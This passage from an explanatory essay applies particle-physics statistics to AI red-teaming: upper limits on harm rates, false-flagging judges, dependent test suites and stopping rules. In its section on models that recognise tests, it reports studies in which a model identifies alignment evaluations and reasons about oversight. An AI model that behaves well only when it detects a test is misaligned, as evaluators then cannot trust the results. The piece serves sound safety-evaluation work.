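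A background does not fix this. If the teams expect three false flags and see none, s/√b is −1.7. The model's safety cannot explain this deficit, because even a model that never does harm would produce three flags on average. The teams either got a low count by chance or overestimated the judge's false-positive rate on this model. If a worse judge raised the expected number of false flags to 12, seeing none would give an s/√b of −3.5, which looks more impressive.

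An analyst could try to fix the method by replacing b with λ, the expected count at the threshold rate. This turns the search for an excess into a test of the reversed null, and the exact Poisson calculation gives the pooled p-value of 0.050 again.

The approximate formulas are unreliable for this purpose. With λ = 3 and no events, S_c12 is −3.5, a p-value of 0.0003, which makes the evidence look more than 100 times stronger than it is. The simpler formula gives 0.042, close to the exact value, but becomes much too conservative as λ grows. With λ = 10, it gives 0.0008 when the exact p-value is 0.00005.

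### Upper limits when there is a background

Physicists who find no convincing excess report the largest signal that their data still allow. With a known background b, the 95% upper limit on the expected number of real events is the value of s for which the probability of seeing n or fewer events is 5%. After zero events, that means solving e^(−(s+b)) = 0.05, which gives

s = 3.0 − b.

Dividing the upper limit on the count by the number of trials gives the upper limit on the harm rate. With no background, a clean run gives the rule of three, which for 3,000 prompts is a limit of 1 in 1,000. The limit falls to 1 in 1,500 with one expected false flag and to 1 in 3,000 with two. With four, the limit is negative, which is impossible for a harm rate.

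The formula is still technically correct, because its limits are too low in at most 5% of repeated experiments. A negative limit shows that this experiment is among that 5%, which Feldman and Cousins say "is not very comforting" in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals* (1998).

The same problem can make a nearly worthless red-team run look conclusive. Suppose a team runs only 100 prompts, with a judge that falsely flags 3% of harmless responses, and sees no flags. A model at the threshold rate would produce 3.1 flags on average, 3 of them false, so the probability of seeing none is 0.045. The usual test would reject the threshold rate at the 5% level, even though a model at that rate would average only 0.1 harmful events in 100 prompts.

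### Two repairs for low counts

Feldman and Cousins change the rule for deciding which counts are surprising. For each possible signal s, they divide the probability of each count n by the highest probability that any permitted signal could give that count. They accept counts from the highest ratio down until the accepted counts have the required total probability. The confidence interval consists of every s for which the observed count is accepted.

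In their example, the background is 3 and the proposed signal is 0.5. The probability of zero events is then 0.030, so an ordinary 90% upper limit would rule this signal out if no events were seen. But even with no signal, the probability would be only 0.050. The ratio of the two is 0.61, high enough for zero to be among the accepted counts, so a signal of 0.5 remains possible.

The other fix is the CLs method, which physicists developed at LEP, an earlier collider at CERN. According to Grosso and colleagues, essentially all collider searches have used it since. It divides the probability of seeing n or fewer events if there is both signal and background by the same probability if there is only background. Physicists exclude a signal if the ratio is below 0.05. *Leaving No Matter Unturned* (2024), a dark-matter study using collider data, explains that this is cautious because the ratio is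 close to 1 when an experiment cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, so the signal is not excluded.

For zero events, the CLs ratio is e^(−(s+b))/e^(−b) = e^(−s). The background cancels, so the upper limit on s is always 3.0. In the test with 100 prompts, the ratio is 0.90, so the threshold rate is far from excluded.

The table gives the 95% limits on the number of real events after a clean run. The last column gives what Feldman and Cousins call the sensitivity, which is the average limit their method would give over many repeats of the test with no signal present.

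| Expected background | Classical limit | Feldman-Cousins limit | CLs limit | Feldman-Cousins sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.09 | 3.00 | 3.09 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.78 | 3.00 | 4.76 |
| 3 | just below 0 | 1.63 | 3.00 | 5.36 |
| 5 | −2.00 | 1.54 | 3.00 | 6.32 |

With the Feldman-Cousins method, a run with no flags gives a tighter upper limit when the expected background is higher. Feldman and Cousins acknowledge that this troubles many people, since a well-designed experiment with no background can end up with a worse limit than a poorly designed one that got lucky. They attribute the objection to misreading a confidence limit as the probability that a hypothesis is true. They recommend publishing the sensitivity whenever the count is below the expected background. For 3,000 prompts with no flags, where three false flags were expected, a team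 would report a limit of 1 in 1,840 alongside a sensitivity of 1 in 560, so readers can see that luck tightened the limit.

CLs seems the better choice when the judge flags nothing. In that case it made no false flags, so the expected number of false flags gives no information about the model's harm rate. A developer also shouldn't be able to strengthen a safety claim by choosing a judge that makes more false flags.

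CLs has the drawback of being stricter than its stated 5%. In the running example, with an expected background of 3, a model at the threshold rate would have about a 0.25% chance of passing. A model that never does harm would pass only 5% of the time, because a single false flag would push the limit above the threshold. This low pass rate is a strong reason to review flags by hand or find a better judge.

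If the count is surprisingly low, the judge should also be checked. Feldman and Cousins advise particular caution when a count as low as the one observed would occur less than 1% of the time even with no signal. Zero flags when five are expected is such a case. The judge may have failed to run properly, or it may have a lower false-positive rate on the target than on the reference model.

### Choosing the kind of limit in advance

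Feldman and Cousins also developed their method because physicists often waited for the data before deciding whether to report an upper limit or a two-sided interval. Feldman and Cousins give the example of a physicist who reports an upper limit if the result is below three standard deviations and a two-sided interval otherwise. For a range of true values, the resulting "90%" intervals contain the true value only 85% of the time.

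A red team that reports an upper limit after a clean run and an estimated harm rate after a bad one would make the same mistake. The Feldman-Cousins method switches automatically and keeps its coverage guarantee, which is why its limit after a clean run with no background is 3.09 instead of 3.00. A developer that commits before testing to reporting an upper limit can use 3.00.

For the four flags with an expected background of 1, the Feldman-Cousins interval is 0.37 to 8.76 real events. Over 3,000 prompts, this is a harm rate between about 1 in 8,100 and 1 in 340. The result is weak evidence of some misbehaviour, but the rate could be above or below 1 in 1,000.

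### Why 95% is enough in physics

Physicists require five standard deviations to claim a discovery but only 95% confidence to exclude a signal. Grosso and colleagues attribute this difference to the consequences of each error. A false discovery can redirect a field's research, while a false exclusion usually does less damage because someone can find the signal later.

In AI safety, unlike in physics, a false exclusion may well do more harm than a false alarm, because it puts an unsafe model into use, while a false alarm only delays a release. If developers applied the five-standard-deviation standard to claims of safety, they would need about 15,000 clean prompts to exclude a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, five times as many as in the running example. Citing physics isn't enough to justify a 95% limit, because the physics convention depends on false exclusions doing little harm.

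Physicists also don't correct exclusion limits for the look-elsewhere effect, even when they test hundreds of possible masses for a new particle. The particle can have only one mass, so at most one of the hypotheses is true, and there is at most one chance to exclude a true hypothesis by mistake. This reasoning does not apply to a red team that tests for ten behaviours, because a model can have all ten. The risk of wrongly clearing at least one behaviour grows with the number of tests, and can reach about 40% for ten independent tests at the 5% level.

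### Combining counts and combining significances

Krasnikov and Bityukov (2010), in *On combining significances*, use an example to show why significances alone are not enough to combine results. Physicists expect 10,000 events a month, but record 10,300 in July and 9,700 in August. If they ignore the direction of the difference, each month has a significance of 3. The two-month total is exactly the 20,000 events expected, so the combined significance is zero.

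Keeping the sign solves this problem. If the August count is 10,100, the two months have significances of 3 and 1, and the total of 400 extra events gives a combined significance of 400/√20,000, or 2.8. Adding August lowers the significance slightly, even though August also had an excess.

Their rule for combining signed significances is a version of Stouffer's method in which the weights are the square roots of the expected counts. It gives the same answer as pooling because each significance multiplied by its weight is the excess, n − b. An analyst who knows the weights can therefore recover the counts and add them directly. Bityukov and colleagues' rule for S_c12, which adds the values and divides by the square root of the number of values, needs no weights, but it relies on the normal approximation, which fails for rare events.

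Pooling can hide an excess in one suite, just as it hid team B's harmful events. If five suites each have a known background of one flag, and one suite has four flags while the others have one each, the excess is 2.1 standard deviations in that suite but only 1.1 in the total. Krasnikov and Bityukov similarly say that combining significances from experiments that select different kinds of events does not in general help to find new physics.

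An uncertain background limits how much extra data can help. For a fractional uncertainty f in the expected count, Krasnikov and Bityukov replace √b with √(b + (fb)²). If the July background is uncertain by 3%, the significance of July's count falls from 3 to 0.95. Adding the August count of 10,100 lowers it to 0.65, because the same 3% error affects both months. Similarly, if every suite used the same judge, more prompts would not correct a mistaken estimate of that judge's false-positive rate.

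Pooling is simpler for upper limits. The sum of independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, so analysts can add up the suites' events, expected backgrounds and prompts, and calculate one limit. If there are no events in any of the five suites, the CLs limit on their average harm rate is 1 in 1,000, even if the teams used judges with very different false-positive rates.

### Uncertain detection efficiency

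A judge's misses, unlike its false positives, reduce what physicists call detection efficiency, the share of real events that an experiment records. In red-teaming, this depends on both the elicitation rate and the judge's ability to recognise harm. If the efficiency is ε, the upper limit after N clean trials is about 3/(εN), so a lower efficiency raises the limit.

The efficiency is an estimate, so in 1992 Robert Cousins and V. L. Highland proposed averaging over its possible values when calculating an upper limit. For a clean run, the limit is the harm rate at which the average probability of seeing nothing is 5%. Cousins and colleagues call the method a hybrid because it uses a probability distribution for an unknown quantity in a calculation that otherwise doesn't allow one. They report that its limits appear to be conservative in practice.

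Moderate uncertainty in the efficiency makes little difference. If the efficiency follows a gamma distribution, a standard choice for quantities that cannot be negative, a relative uncertainty of 10% raises the 3.0 in the formula to 3.04, 20% raises it to 3.2, and 50% raises it to 4.5.

The HarmBench classifier caught 27 of the 48 harmful responses in Wan and colleagues' study, an efficiency of 56%. If the prompts elicit every harm, this efficiency weakens the limit in the running example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 563. The efficiency estimate has a relative uncertainty of about 13% because it comes from only 48 responses, but averaging over that uncertainty weakens the limit only slightly further, to 1 in 550. Using the 95% lower limit on the efficiency (about 43%), the more cautious approach described for positive controls, gives about 1 in 430.

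The averaging method fails if the whole procedure might never work on this model. If there is even a 10% chance of that, the average probability of a clean run cannot fall to 5%, so there is no finite 95% upper limit.

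## When test suites are not independent

Pooled counts, Fisher's and Stouffer's methods and combined Poisson limits all assume that the suites are independent. Two suites are independent if, for a model with a given harm rate, the result of one gives no information about the result of the other. For clean results this means that, at any harm rate θ,

P(both suites clean) = P(first suite clean) × P(second suite clean).

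A model at the threshold rate of 1 in 1,000 passes one suite of 600 prompts 55% of the time and two independent suites 30% of the time. But if the second team unknowingly reuses the first team's prompts, and the model answers them the same way, it passes both suites 55% of the time, so the second clean result adds no evidence.

Even independent suites tend to give clean results together, because a model with a low harm rate is likely to pass every suite. Agreement is evidence of safety when it arises this way, but it is misleading when it has another cause, such as shared prompts, a shared judge or a model that recognises all the suites as tests.

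### Separate teams, shared mistakes

Having five different teams write the five suites does not guarantee that the suites are independent. Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority when the versions disagree. The method is most useful if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

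Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. All worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss it with one another. A program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases and compared its output with that of a trusted version.

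Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, which is 100.5 standard deviations more than expected. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding led to wrong answers in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people who work separately still get them wrong. They did not blame the specification for the shared faults.

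The equivalent failure in red-teaming is a test suite that misses a behaviour. Teams that read the same papers and start from the same public attacks may well overlook the same triggers.

AI systems make shared mistakes too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. In 87 of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents for which the researchers could calculate a correlation, both programs failed on exactly the same cases. The failures were concentrated in two of the 15 launch conditions. Many programs got these wrong by calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

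Redundancy still helped. When three programs voted, the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131. In the 1986 experiment, no case caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail. A red team needs only one suite, rather than a majority, to find the behaviour. Suites that share some weaknesses are therefore still useful, though less so than independent ones.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much less voting helps when failures are not independent. They had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems and simulated votes among three or five solutions. Voting achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all the solutions. Red teams that use the same attacker model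 to write their prompts might lose a similar share of the benefit of combining their results, although these figures come from code, not attacks.

### Repeated prompts

The most obvious link between suites is their prompts. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured how similar the prompts in AdvBench are to one another. More than 45% of its 520 prompts had at least one near-identical partner at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% did at 0.99. Suppose the model always treats near-identical prompts alike. If 45% of the prompts belong to groups of two or more, AdvBench contains at most about 403 different requests, and the upper limit after a clean run rises from 1 in 174 to at least 1 in 135.

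Different suites can also repeat the same requests. Golchin and Wetter list StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench, SG-Bench and SORRY-Bench as key derivatives of AdvBench and HarmBench. A developer who cites clean results on several of these suites could be counting some requests more than once.

The amount of overlap between popular suites is harder to judge. Kaur concludes from the comparison of AdvBench and HarmBench with real user queries that the two suites cover a narrow and partly redundant region of possible attacks. The narrowness is clear, but the redundancy is less clear because, on two measures of the distance between sets of texts, the suites were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020).

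In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) also found that the prompts from five public safety benchmarks formed distinct clusters by type of harm, and that the benchmarks covered these types unevenly. GretelAI's benchmark concentrated on privacy, for instance, and WildGuardMix on self-harm. Suites on different topics are less likely to repeat one another, but they are also less likely to have the same harm rate, which makes the pooled count harder to interpret.

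Similar wording is only a rough guide to whether test suites are dependent. They are dependent if the model tends to fail on prompts from both suites together. A model may answer two paraphrases differently, yet fail on two requests with no words in common because of the same weakness.

### Shared judges

Five teams with different prompts may still use the same judge. If that judge cannot recognise some kind of harmful answer, all five suites will miss it. Adding a second judge helps less than it would if the judges' errors were independent, because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

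*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong in a large set of benchmark results, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Two models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies.

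Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine judge models from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. By Kohli's calculation, the panel contained as much information as 2.2 independent judges. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

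People disagree on many of these items, so some shared errors are unsurprising. But Kohli also simulated independent judges who found the hard items hard, and difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. The effect may differ in size for judging harm, which this panel did not do.

The link between correlation and shared misses has an exact formula. If two judges miss harmful answers with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their misses have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss the same answer is

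p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two judges each miss 10% of harmful answers, both would miss the same harmful answer 1% of the time if their misses were independent, but 4.2% of the time if their misses had a correlation of 0.36.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to test whether using judges from different model families is safer. They tested 15 models on claims known to be true or false, and tried to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one reading method, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% and 8.9%. With another method, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual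 pairs, so a team choosing judges should probably give more weight to their accuracy than to who made them.

A team can also check how much its result depends on the judge by scoring the same answers with several judges. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) tests 13 open models on five harm benchmarks to separate the effects of the prompts and the scoring. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but the ranks of fine-tuned models often changed.

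Agreement between very different tests is reassuring only if they measure the right thing. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ranked models by how often they misbehaved when continuing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They compared this ranking with one from Petri, which builds artificial scenarios to bring out serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs were in the same order.

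Two accurate, independent tests would agree in this way, but Sheahan and Carroll point out that both rankings might mainly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up or being too compliant. In that case, good results from both would be weak evidence about serious misbehaviour. They also replaced their judge with an older OpenAI model, o3, and got almost the same ranking of 15 models. Since both judges came from OpenAI, this does little to rule out a shared bias.

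### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises tests can produce clean results in every suite, even if the teams share no prompts and no judge. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests are to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. To simulate deployment, they took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply.

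They used a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify each transcript as coming from a test or not. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment evaluation, and another searched for any reasoning about how the model's behaviour was being overseen.

| Setting | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
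| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |

The copy also recognised at least 98.9% of the transcripts from ordinary capability tests in coding and mathematics. Its reasoning suggests that it relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently during it, but monitors judged that reasoning about tests and oversight affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployment.

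If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the number of suites hardly matters. Kaur argues that when a model adopts a single policy for anything it classifies as a test, every result depends on that one choice. No number of suites can then provide more information than the choice does. A simulated deployment is much harder to recognise as a test, so it is a useful addition to five hand-written suites. But it covers ordinary conversations, so a rare behaviour that needs a deliberate attack may never appear.

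### The cost of counting a result twice

Suppose a test gives a p-value of 0.10, and an analyst mistakes three reports of it for three independent results. Fisher's sum is −2 × 3 × ln 0.10, or 13.8, which gives a combined p-value of 0.032. Stouffer's method gives 0.013. Both are significant at the 5% level, although the single result they are based on is not.

The pooled count is just as vulnerable to dependence. A model at the threshold rate passes all 1,000 prompts 37% of the time. If three teams report the same 1,000 clean answers, the pooled count becomes 3,000 and the p-value falls from 0.37 to 0.05.

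The table shows how often each method would wrongly reject a true null hypothesis at the 5% level if all the results were copies of a single result. The figures for Fisher and Stouffer assume a continuous p-value. The pooled figures are for clean suites with 3,000 prompts in total and a threshold of 1 in 1,000.

| Copies of one result | Fisher | Stouffer | Pooled count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
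| 3 | 12% | 17% | 37% |
| 5 | 16% | 23% | 55% |

The last row shows the worst case for the running example, in which all five teams use the same 600 prompts and get the same answers. A model at the threshold would then pass 55% of the time instead of 5%.

### Families of related prompts

Most dependence is less extreme than exact copying. Prompt writers often produce many versions of one request, and a model that resists one version is more likely to resist the others. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from each household, and Kaur applies their standard correction to red-teaming.

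Suppose the prompts come in families of m, and any two prompts in a family have outcomes with correlation ρ. One prompt's outcome has variance θ(1 − θ). The number of harmful answers in a family has a variance of m × θ(1 − θ) from the individual prompts, plus m(m − 1) × ρ × θ(1 − θ) from the pairs. This is larger than the variance for independent prompts by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

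The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 882 independent ones. Kohli's figure of 2.2 judges comes from the same formula, with nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391. As a family grows, its effective size approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.1 even a thousand paraphrases of one request are equivalent to fewer than ten independent prompts.

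Kaur describes the effective sample size as a first approximation and prefers to model the families directly. In the beta-binomial model, each family has its own harm rate, which varies around the average θ according to a beta distribution. When ρ is close to 0, all families have nearly the same rate. When ρ is close to 1, almost every family is either entirely harmless or entirely harmful. With s = (1 − ρ)/ρ, the probability that a family of m prompts is clean is the product of

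1 − θs/(s + j)

for every j from 0 to m − 1. The upper limit is the θ at which the probability of all families being clean is 5%.

The table applies both methods to the running example, on the assumption that the 3,000 prompts form 120 families of 25.

| Correlation within families (ρ) | Effective sample size | Limit from effective sample size | Limit from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
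| 0.01 | 2,419 | 1 in 810 | 1 in 900 |
| 0.1 | 882 | 1 in 295 | 1 in 490 |
| 0.5 | 231 | 1 in 77 | 1 in 150 |
| 1 | 120 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 40 |

If the prompts in each family always succeed or fail together, the five suites contain only 120 independent trials and the limit is 1 in 40. The p-value for the threshold rate rises from 0.050 to 0.89.

The two methods differ because a clean result depends only on how many families would contain at least one harmful answer, while the design effect measures variance. For rare harms, the effective sample size gives close to the worst possible limit at a given correlation, so it is the more cautious choice. The beta-binomial limit is less pessimistic, but it depends on the beta distribution accurately describing how families differ.

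The same correction applies when a team samples several responses to each prompt. In Anthropic's test of Claude 2, which used five samples per prompt, the model answered one flagged prompt badly in about half of the samples. Suppose a suite has 600 prompts with five responses each, and the correlation between responses to the same prompt is 0.5. The design effect is then 3, so the 3,000 responses give as much information as 1,000 independent ones. If the model always gives the same response to a prompt, the extra samples add no information.

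Clean suites do not help to estimate ρ, because an analyst needs some harmful answers to see whether they cluster. The estimate has to come from other data, perhaps from an earlier model that failed more often on the same prompts. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* about software that must fail extremely rarely. They argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently, and that the other arguments for this assumption are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

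### The ceiling set by a shared blind spot

The design effect describes dependence between prompts, and a team can offset that dependence by writing more prompt families. A blind spot shared by every suite is more serious because it limits how much evidence clean results can provide, however many there are.

Let π be the probability that, if the model is unsafe, every suite misses the behaviour. The cause might be an unusual trigger, a judge that cannot recognise the harm or a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. However many prompts the suites contain, an unsafe model then passes them all with probability at least π, and a safe model with probability at most 1, so

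P(all clean if safe) / P(all clean if unsafe) ≤ 1/π.

If π is 0.1, clean results can never favour safety by a factor of more than 10. Someone who began with even odds must still think there is at least a 0.1/1.1, or 9%, probability that the model is unsafe.

In the running example, suppose a safe model never does harm and an unsafe one does harm on 1 in 1,000 prompts. Without a blind spot, the 3,000 clean prompts favour safety by a factor of about 20. With π = 0.1, an unsafe model passes with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0497, or 0.145, and the factor falls to 6.9.

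| Clean prompts | Chance the model is unsafe, no blind spot | Chance the model is unsafe, π = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 4.7% | 12.6% |
| 30,000 | less than one in a trillion | 9.1% |

Adding suites raises the ceiling only if it lowers the chance that all of them are blind to the behaviour. Suppose each suite has a 10% chance of being blind to it. If these blind spots were independent, two suites would both be blind 1% of the time, and the ceiling would be 100. If they had a correlation of 0.36, as in Gorbett and colleagues' same-family pairs, both would be blind 4.2% of the time, and the ceiling would be about 24. If the two suites were always blind together, the ceiling would stay at 10. Adding a sixth suite of a new kind may therefore strengthen the evidence more than running ten times as many prompts of the old kind.

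Any particular value of π is hard to justify, though positive controls can help if they hide the behaviour in the same way as the target might. Leaving π out of the calculation is the same as setting it to zero, the value most favourable to the developer. That choice is also a judgement, so the fact that π is based largely on judgement is not a good reason to omit it.

### Corrections for dependent p-values

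Brown's method, published in 1975, adapts Fisher's method for dependent tests when the analyst knows how strongly they are correlated. If all k null hypotheses are true, Fisher's sum averages 2k whether or not the tests are independent, but positive correlation increases its variance, V. Brown therefore compares the sum with a chi-square distribution with 8k²/V degrees of freedom, scaled by V/(4k). This scaled distribution has the same mean and variance as the sum, but it is still an approximation.

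For three copies of a p-value of 0.10, V is 36 instead of 12. The multiplier is then 3, there are 2 degrees of freedom, and the combined p-value is 0.10, the same as for a single copy. If the terms of Fisher's sum instead have a correlation of 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.075.

With the five clean suites, however, the correction oddly makes the evidence seem stronger when the suites are copies of one another. Fisher's method gives 0.815 if the suites are independent, while Brown's gives 0.549 if they are perfectly correlated. The 0.549 is right, because five copies of a suite provide the same evidence as one, and the 0.815 is wrong because Fisher's method is so poorly suited to clean results.

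Often nobody knows how the test suites are correlated. Vovk and Wang (2018), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, study methods that are valid however the tests depend on one another. The simplest is to double the average p-value. The plain average is not valid, because it can be small too often when every null hypothesis is true. Vovk and Wang cite an older proof that no factor below 2 is enough in general. Another method is to multiply the geometric mean (the kth root of the product of k p-values) by e, about 2.72. The better-known Bonferroni method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests.

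| Method | Needs | Three p-values of 0.10 | Five clean suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | Independence | 0.032 | 0.815 |
| Brown, assuming perfect correlation | Known correlations | 0.10 | 0.549 |
| Twice the average | Nothing about dependence | 0.20 | 1 |
| e times the geometric mean | Nothing about dependence | 0.27 | 1 |
| Bonferroni | Nothing about dependence | 0.30 | 1 |
| Largest p-value | Nothing about dependence | 0.10 | 0.549 |

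Wang later showed that multiplying the geometric mean by e also works for mid-p-values. For the five clean suites this gives 0.75, which is stronger evidence than a value of 1 but weaker than the 0.549 from a single suite.

This protection requires many more prompts. Five equal suites would need 3,688 clean prompts each, or 18,440 in total, to bring twice the average p-value down to 0.05. One suite, chosen before testing began, would need 2,995. If the dependence between suites is completely unknown, a developer who wants a small p-value does better to put all the prompts in one carefully designed suite, though the prompts within it must still be independent. Doubling the average is more useful when the p-values differ widely. For four results of 0.001 and one of 0.10, it gives 0.042, while the largest p-value is 0.10.

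None of these corrections fixes a blind spot, because they all assume that each p-value is valid on its own. If the model recognises a suite as a test and behaves well, it passes every time, whatever its harm rate in real use. The suite's p-value of 0.549 is then wrong before anyone combines it with another. Even with 18,440 prompts, twice the average p-value would be 0.05 for a model that was certain to pass. Averaging e-values, another way to combine evidence under unknown dependence, has the same limitation.

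Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers do not rely on separate designs alone to remove common faults. They also work out how all the copies could fail together and change the designs to make this less likely. A red team could likewise list the ways all five suites might miss the behaviour, then build the next suite to catch it in at least one of those cases.

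## Stopping rules and adaptive red-teaming

Building the next suite around the weaknesses of the last five is good practice, but earlier results then help decide what the testers do next. The calculations so far have mostly assumed a fixed plan, in which each team chooses its prompts and how many to use before seeing any answers, and the model does not change.

Real red teams may depart from this plan by deciding when to stop as they go, writing each prompt in light of earlier answers, or testing again after the developer has changed the model. Flexible stopping can raise the chance of certifying an unsafe model, but statistical methods can correct for it. Adaptive prompts are a harder problem because they change which harm rate the test measures. Changing the model creates a new model with its own harm rate.

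### Stopping at the first harm

Many teams plan to run N prompts but stop early if the model produces a harmful output, since one is enough to send the model back to the developers. A clean result is still valid under this rule. The probability of completing all N prompts without a harmful output is (1 − θ)^N, the same as under a fixed plan, because the rule only shortens runs that have already produced one. If the five teams in the running example had used this rule, their pooled p-value would still be 0.050.

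The stopping rule does matter when the run is not clean. Suppose the first harmful event comes on trial 2,000. If the team had planned to run exactly 2,000 trials, the p-value is the probability of one event or none at the threshold rate, which is 0.41. If the team had planned to stop at the first harmful event, the p-value is the probability of getting through 1,999 trials without one at that rate, which is 0.135. The data are the same in both cases, so a reader needs to know the rule to calculate the p-value.

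### Continuing until the limit clears the threshold

Suppose instead that the team sees one harmful event in 3,000 prompts, which gives an upper limit of 1 in 630, and keeps testing until the limit falls below 1 in 1,000. Under the Poisson approximation, this would take 2,996 prompts with no harmful events (one more than the exact calculation requires). With one harmful event it takes 4,744 prompts in total, with two 6,296 and with three 7,754.

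Each of these limits would be valid if the team had fixed that number of trials in advance. The trouble is that a model at the threshold rate now has several chances to pass. Its expected count is 2.996 at the first look, so it passes there with probability

e^(−2.996) = 0.050.

To pass at the second look instead, it must produce exactly one harmful event in the first 2,996 trials and none in the next 1,748. The probability of this is

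2.996 × e^(−2.996) × e^(−1.748) = 2.996 × e^(−4.744) = 0.026.

The total is 0.076, so the nominal 5% error rate has become 7.6%. The same reasoning gives the other rows of the table.

| Harmful events allowed | Trials at this look | Chance that a model at the threshold has passed by now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,996 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 4,744 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 6,296 | 9.4% |
| 3 | 7,754 | 10.8% |

Checking after every prompt would not worsen these figures, because the limit can first drop below the threshold only at these points. But the total keeps rising as long as the team is willing to continue. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) that anyone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value will eventually reject a true null hypothesis. The error can grow much faster with continuous measurements than with rare events. In *Claims,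 Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), Patra and Jha simulated studies comparing two groups that did not differ. Checking the data up to 100 times and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produced a false effect in 37.6% of the studies.

A team can avoid the problem by deciding in advance when to check its results. If it allows a 2.5% error rate at each of two checks, it can certify the model after 3,688 trials with no harmful events, or after 5,572 trials with at most one. The overall error rate is then about 3.9%.

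Fisher's method is useful in a more flexible solution from drug trials. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) describes a two-stage test based on the product of the two stages' p-values. Researchers set the critical values in advance, but they can choose the size of the second stage after seeing the results of the first. For example, they might reject the null hypothesis after the first stage if its p-value is at most 0.025, and otherwise run a second stage and reject if the product is at most 0.0068. These values keep the overall probability of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis at or below 5%.

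Under this plan, a team with one harmful event in its first 3,000 prompts (p = 0.20) could still certify the model after about 3,380 further clean prompts. The unplanned extension would have required only about 1,740. The additional prompts are needed to keep the second chance from inflating the error rate.

### Suites that go unreported

A developer can get the same kind of second chance by choosing which suites to publish. Suppose it commissions ten suites of 600 prompts and the model is exactly at the threshold rate. Each suite has a 55% chance of being clean, so there is a 74% chance that at least five are clean. If the developer publishes only five of the clean ones, readers will calculate a pooled p-value of 0.050. Even at twice the threshold rate, there is about a 15% chance of getting at least five clean suites.

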